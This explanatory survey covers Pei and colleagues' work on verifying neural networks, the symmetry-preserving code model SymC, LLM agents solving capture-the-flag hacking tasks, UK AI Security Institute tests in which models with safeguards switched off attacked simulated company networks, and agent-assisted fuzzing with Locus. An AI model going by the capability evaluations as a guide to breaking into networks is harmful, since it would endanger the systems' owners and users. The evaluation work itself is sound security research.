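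ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks, but the largest network is now VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (learned numbers). DeepXplore had tested the same network in 2017, when it was not yet possible to prove anything about a network that size. The 18 VGG-16 problems vary greatly in difficulty because some allow a single pixel to change and others all 150,528 input values. The networks in a vision transformer benchmark have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The verifiers are therefore far from being able to handle large language models, and it is also hard to say what property one would want to prove about such models.

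A correct proof may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. ReluVal deals with this by rounding its ranges outwards. In earlier competitions, the tolerance for rounding meant that a proof of safety and a counterexample to it could both count as correct, so the organisers tightened the rules in 2026.

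### A guarantee built into the network

A verifier has to start again for each network and each range of inputs. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead presents SymC, a network designed so that its answer cannot change under certain rewritings of a program. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

A code symmetry is a change to a program that preserves what it does, so that every input still gives the same output. Pei uses this example:

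```
x = 5
y = 6
z = x + y
```

Swapping the first two lines makes no difference, but the third has to stay last because it needs both values.

SymC first analyses the program without running it and draws a dependence graph, with an arrow between two statements wherever their order matters. Here, arrows run from "x = 5" and "y = 6" to the last line, but no arrow connects those two statements. The allowed swaps form a mathematical group, meaning one can perform them in succession and undo any of them.

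The network itself is a transformer. In its attention layers, each part of the program collects information from the others, giving more weight to some than to others. In an ordinary transformer the weights depend on what the parts contain and on their positions in the text, so swapping two lines changes the calculation. SymC uses distances in the dependence graph in place of text positions:

attention weights = softmax(match between contents + distance in the graph)

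Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Swapping "x = 5" and "y = 6" changes neither the contents nor the distances, so the network calculates the same vectors in a different order. If the task needs one answer about the whole program, a final step can average the vectors. An average doesn't depend on order, so the prediction stays the same whatever the network has learned.

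A model that ignored order altogether would be simpler, but it would also miss swaps that break the program. On a task about memory use, SymC did 14.5% better than an otherwise identical network that ignored order, and 36.4% better than one that used ordinary text positions.

Pei and colleagues compared SymC, which had no pretraining, with much larger models on naming functions and detecting defects. The scores below are from before any swaps, and higher is better.

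| Model | Parameters | Naming score | Names changed by swaps | Defect score | Defect answers changed by swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 68 million | 36.3 | 0% | 68.8 | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 3 billion | 33.9 | 14% | 49.2 | 6.8% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 31.7 | 18% | 51.0 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 | not disclosed | 30.3 | 43% | 51.6 | 13.5% |

The swaps changed many of the larger models' answers without making them worse overall. GPT-4 gave a different name in 43% of cases, but its score went from 30.3 to 30.7. SymC guarantees only consistency, which a model could achieve without being accurate by reporting "no defect" for every program.

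The guarantee also leaves out many harmless changes. It does not cover renaming a variable, which fooled code2vec, though Pei and colleagues say the method could be extended to it. Inserting or deleting unused code is harder to include because a deletion cannot be undone from the remaining code alone, so it does not fit into a group. Many compiler optimizations have no known description in terms of groups. On several kinds of rewriting that SymC had not seen in training, including renaming and added unused code, it beat GPT-4 by 16.1%, but Code Llama beat SymC by 10%. Pei and colleagues attribute Code Llama's lead to its training on ordinary language, which helps with naming functions.

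Even for reordering, the guarantee covers only the orders that the dependence graph allows. To be safe, SymC's analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so it misses some harmless swaps. Extra arrows in the graph can remove valid symmetries, although the paper argues that a graph with extra arrows keeps all the symmetries of the exact graph. For example, three independent statements can appear in six different orders, and an arrow between two of them rules out half. A malware author gains nothing by shuffling statements that the graph shows to be independent, but could still try renaming variables or adding unused code.

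## Language models as hackers

The tools described so far analyse or test software and leave the next step to a person. A language agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command itself. In a 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues tested how well such an agent could hack. Pei is the fourth of the paper's five authors, and the other four had already announced the set of test tasks, InterCode-CTF, in *InterCode* (2023).

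### One hundred puzzles

CTF stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which players find a hidden string of text, the flag, by solving a puzzle or exploiting a deliberately flawed program. Yang and colleagues took 100 problems from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Two of them solved each problem on the contest's website, rebuilt it in a sandbox (an isolated Linux system where mistakes do no harm) and solved it again there. This took them six hours in total.

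The agent was GPT-4 with a simple prompt. On each turn it could run code in Python or Bash, the language of the Linux command line, and it had ten turns to submit the right flag. The team also tried GPT-3.5 and two open models, but these could not reliably write commands in the required format.

One task provides a compressed copy of a disk and the name of a file on it. The agent decompressed the copy, made sure it had the Sleuth Kit forensic tools, and listed the sections of the disk. The list showed that the Linux section started at position 2048. The agent searched that section for the file name, found the file's number, 18291, used it to print the contents, and submitted the flag. It could not have known either number at the start, so it had to read the results of its commands.

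| Category | Typical work | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General Skills | using the command line and simple scripts | 20 of 33 |
| Reverse Engineering | working out what a program does from its code | 7 of 27 |
| Cryptography | breaking ciphers | 4 of 19 |
| Forensics | recovering hidden data from files | 7 of 15 |
| Binary Exploitation | making a compiled program misbehave | 0 of 4 |
| Web Exploitation | finding flaws in websites | 2 of 2 |
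| Total | | 40 of 100 |

GPT-4 completed ten turns in under 30 seconds, while the researchers needed an average of 3.5 minutes per task and up to 15 minutes for the hard ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because they solved every task, while GPT-4 used all ten turns only on tasks it failed.

The model's successful runs took three or four turns, and according to the paper, none took five or more. The disk-image run took six, so either it was not part of the scored experiment or the paper's statement is wrong. When the model's first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes.

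### What held GPT-4 back

Yang and colleagues concluded that language agents have basic security knowledge but cannot perform multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box". The disk-image run is a counterexample if this means that agents can never perform such tasks. The qualifier "out-of-the-box" also matters because the experiment tested one model with one prompt in one sandbox.

The sandbox itself may have caused some of the failures. In one of the paper's examples of repetition, the task provides a program that reveals the flag to anyone who enters the right password. GPT-4 read the program, found the password, "1e1a", and ran this:

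```
python3 -c 'print("1e1a")' | python3 level1.py
```

The first half prints the password, and the vertical bar passes it to the program as if someone had typed it. This should have worked, but the only output was "1e1a". The program's password prompt didn't appear, so the second half apparently never ran. The most likely explanation is that the sandbox ran commands starting with "python" directly, without the shell that interprets the bar. GPT-4 still deserves some of the criticism, since it submitted the password as the flag and then repeated the same failed steps. In a working shell, though, the flag would probably have appeared on its third turn.

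The prompt's instruction to reply only with code was also a handicap, because it kept GPT-4 from reasoning in writing before it chose a command. The prompt did help with one of the tasks GPT-4 solved, because it contained a worked solution to that task, including the flag.

The ten-turn limit seems less important, because GPT-4's successes came early and it mostly repeated itself in later turns. Players post solutions to picoCTF problems online, and GPT-4 may have seen some in training. That would have raised its score, so it cannot explain the low result, but it is a bigger concern for the high scores that followed.

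### Later scores on the same tasks

About a year later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, solved 81 of 85 tasks, as they report in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They left out 15 of the original 100 because 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required a model that could process images, and one had a flag that no longer matched. Their best agent used GPT-4o to choose commands and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to plan. It had up to five attempts at each task.

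Turtayev and colleagues also list two earlier results. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, and EnIGMA, an agent with special tools for operating interactive programs, solved 72 of 100. They present their own 95% as a clear advance on EnIGMA's 72%, but EnIGMA was scored on all 100 tasks, including 15 that they excluded as unusable. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved about 85% of the remaining 85.

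Their experiments with GPT-4o show how much the agent's design mattered, because the model stayed the same:

| Design | Attempts per task | Solved by GPT-4o, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to 2023, 10 turns | 1 | 26 |
| Similar to 2023, 10 turns | 10 | 43 |
| New design, 30 turns | 5 | 79 |

The biggest improvement came from having the model write a thought before each command, which the 2023 prompt had forbidden. The new agent could also see its full history and longer outputs, and it had more security tools. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent lost eight tasks when they went back to the original method of reading the model's commands, but only four when they cut its turns from 30 to 10.

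Using a newer model did not by itself raise the score. In the old design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks at the first attempt, while the original GPT-4 solved 40. So the 2023 result was a fair measurement of one simple agent, but it underestimated what the models of the time could do with modest help.

The same team worried that its agent had seen the answers. The agent sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different task. When the team told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. It may have remembered the flags, or those tasks may have been very easy. The test also would not detect an agent that remembered how to solve a task but not its flag.

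*CTFusion* (2026) gives reason to take this worry seriously. It tested two agents in live contests with new problems, and their average success rates were 7.2% and 5.3%. The same agents did much better on an older public collection, although the live problems may also have been harder.

InterCode-CTF is now too easy to distinguish the leading models. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent that ranked above the 88th percentile of more than 10,000 human teams on 89 picoCTF problems. InterCode-CTF is still useful for weaker systems. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small models that people can run on their own computers.

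### Better models, better tools, longer runs

Since 2023, the models and the software around them have improved, and agents can now work for hours. Published comparisons can partly separate the effects of these changes.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, gave one simple agent 30 web-hacking problems with no published solutions. With GPT-4.1 it solved 9, and with GPT-5 it solved 19. They then added a second model instance to criticise each command and a third to plan the attack. The total stayed at 19, but the number of problems solved in all three runs rose from 12 to 16, and the average cost fell from $0.90 to $0.59. Here the better model solved more problems, and the better software made success more reliable and cheaper. (The team calls 19 of 30 "below human-level", but it had chosen 30 problems that its own members had solved, so the human score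 was bound to be perfect.)

The software used to run a model made more difference on a real network than on CTF problems. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had agents and ten professionals look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each participant on the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws found. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in the agent program CyAgent, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 53.2 in the team's own program, ARTEMIS. On a set of CTF problems, ARTEMIS and CyAgent did about equally well with GPT-5.

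The length of the runs may explain this. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten hours that counted by summarising its progress and restarting with a cleared memory, which helps little on a short puzzle.

Longer runs do not account for all the progress, however. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The estimate limited the text a model could process to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words), so the increase did not come from letting models run for longer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber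 attack tests* reports that the institute sees cyberattack skills increasingly as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

### The UK network tests

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

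The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Building and securing it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

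| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 struggled to change its approach after one failed command. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, so its success did not depend on more time or money.

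The test conditions favoured the models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off their cyber safeguards. The results therefore don't show what the public versions will do for a user. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company's defenders might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

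Even so, the institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

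### Locus

Pei's later work on finding flaws uses the language model for a narrower task. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to speed up fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Pei is the last of the six authors.

A coverage-guided fuzzer favours inputs that reach new parts of the program. A directed fuzzer targets one suspected flaw, perhaps to confirm a warning from static analysis or to produce a working exploit. It needs a measure of progress, often the number of steps through the code between an input's path and the flaw.

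That measure fails for a flaw in libpng, a widely used library for reading PNG images. A PNG file consists of chunks. One optional chunk holds the palette, which lists the image's colours, and other chunks hold the compressed picture. Only a file with too large a palette triggers the flaw. But libpng reads the chunks in a loop, with a separate branch for each type, and all the branches are equally far from the flaw. The measure therefore doesn't steer the fuzzer towards the palette branch, and the fuzzer wastes hours on files without a palette.

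The agent in Locus searches the program's code, traces which functions call which, and writes extra checks. For this flaw, it wrote a check that stops the run if the file has no palette. The first version was correct but nearly useless, because it came just before an existing check that did almost the same thing. The agent then moved it to an earlier function, right after the loop that reads the chunks, and finally into the loop itself, at the point where libpng reaches the picture data. The PNG standard requires the palette to come before the picture data, so a file without one by that point can never trigger the flaw. With this three-line change, AFLGo, a directed fuzzer, found the flaw in two and a half hours instead of about 20.

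A check may stop a run only if that run could not have reached the flaw. In other words, for every input:

original program reaches the flaw ⟹ program with checks reaches the flaw

The paper's Definition 1 has this implication backwards. A program whose checks stopped every run immediately would satisfy the printed version, and no fuzzer would find anything in it. Definition 3 correctly requires the check to be true whenever the condition for the flaw is true.

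To enforce the rule, Locus uses symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with symbols in place of concrete inputs. It looks for a path where the check fails and the flaw still occurs. If it finds one, Locus rejects the check and the agent tries again. Zhu and colleagues measured the value of this step with AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer. The table shows four of the five flaws they tried:

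| Program with the flaw | AFL++ alone | With unvalidated checks | With validated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| libsndfile (audio files) | 7.5 minutes | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| libpng | 14.8 hours | not found in 24 hours | 11.4 hours |
| libtiff (TIFF images) | 43 minutes | 9.4 hours | 11 minutes |
| SQLite (database) | 2.9 hours | 15.1 hours | 1.4 hours |

Without validation, the agent's mistakes could make the fuzzer far slower than it would be with no help. Even with validation, loops can create more paths than the tool can explore, and the authors acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee that every accepted check is safe.

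Locus helped eight fuzzers find known flaws 41.6 times as fast on average. The average was 70.3 times for the four directed fuzzers and 13 times for the four coverage-guided ones. SelectFuzz, a directed fuzzer, greatly raises the overall and directed averages. Its average speed-up was 214.2 times, compared with 17 to 28 for the other directed fuzzers, and two of its 21 measured flaws account for almost three quarters of that average. Its median speed-up was only 2.9 times, which is still useful given that the language model cost about $0.72 per flaw.

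Zhu and colleagues also looked for new bugs in software that others had already fuzzed heavily. The abstract reports eight previously unpatched bugs, but the conclusion and the detailed results give seven: four in the media player VLC, two in libarchive and one in libming. In repeat runs without Locus, AFL++ found two of the seven and SelectFuzz found three.

### Pei's stated views on AI hacking

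Pei's published statements on language models as hackers come from these two papers, which he wrote with co-authors. In 2023, Yang and colleagues warned that people could misuse language agents for cyberattacks. They thought the agents might be fast and efficient enough to become "extremely adept" at finding vulnerabilities, manipulating people and breaking into real systems, and argued that guiding the technology would require evidence of what it can do. GPT-4's score gave little immediate cause for alarm, but the warning was about where such agents might lead, and the Zero Energy results bear out the concern about breaking into networks.

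In Locus, Zhu and colleagues briefly remark that language models' errors are "inevitable", so they limit the model to writing checks that a compiler and symbolic execution can test before fuzzing begins. Pei and colleagues later took the same approach to proofs in ExVerus, where a proof is accepted only if it passes the verifier.
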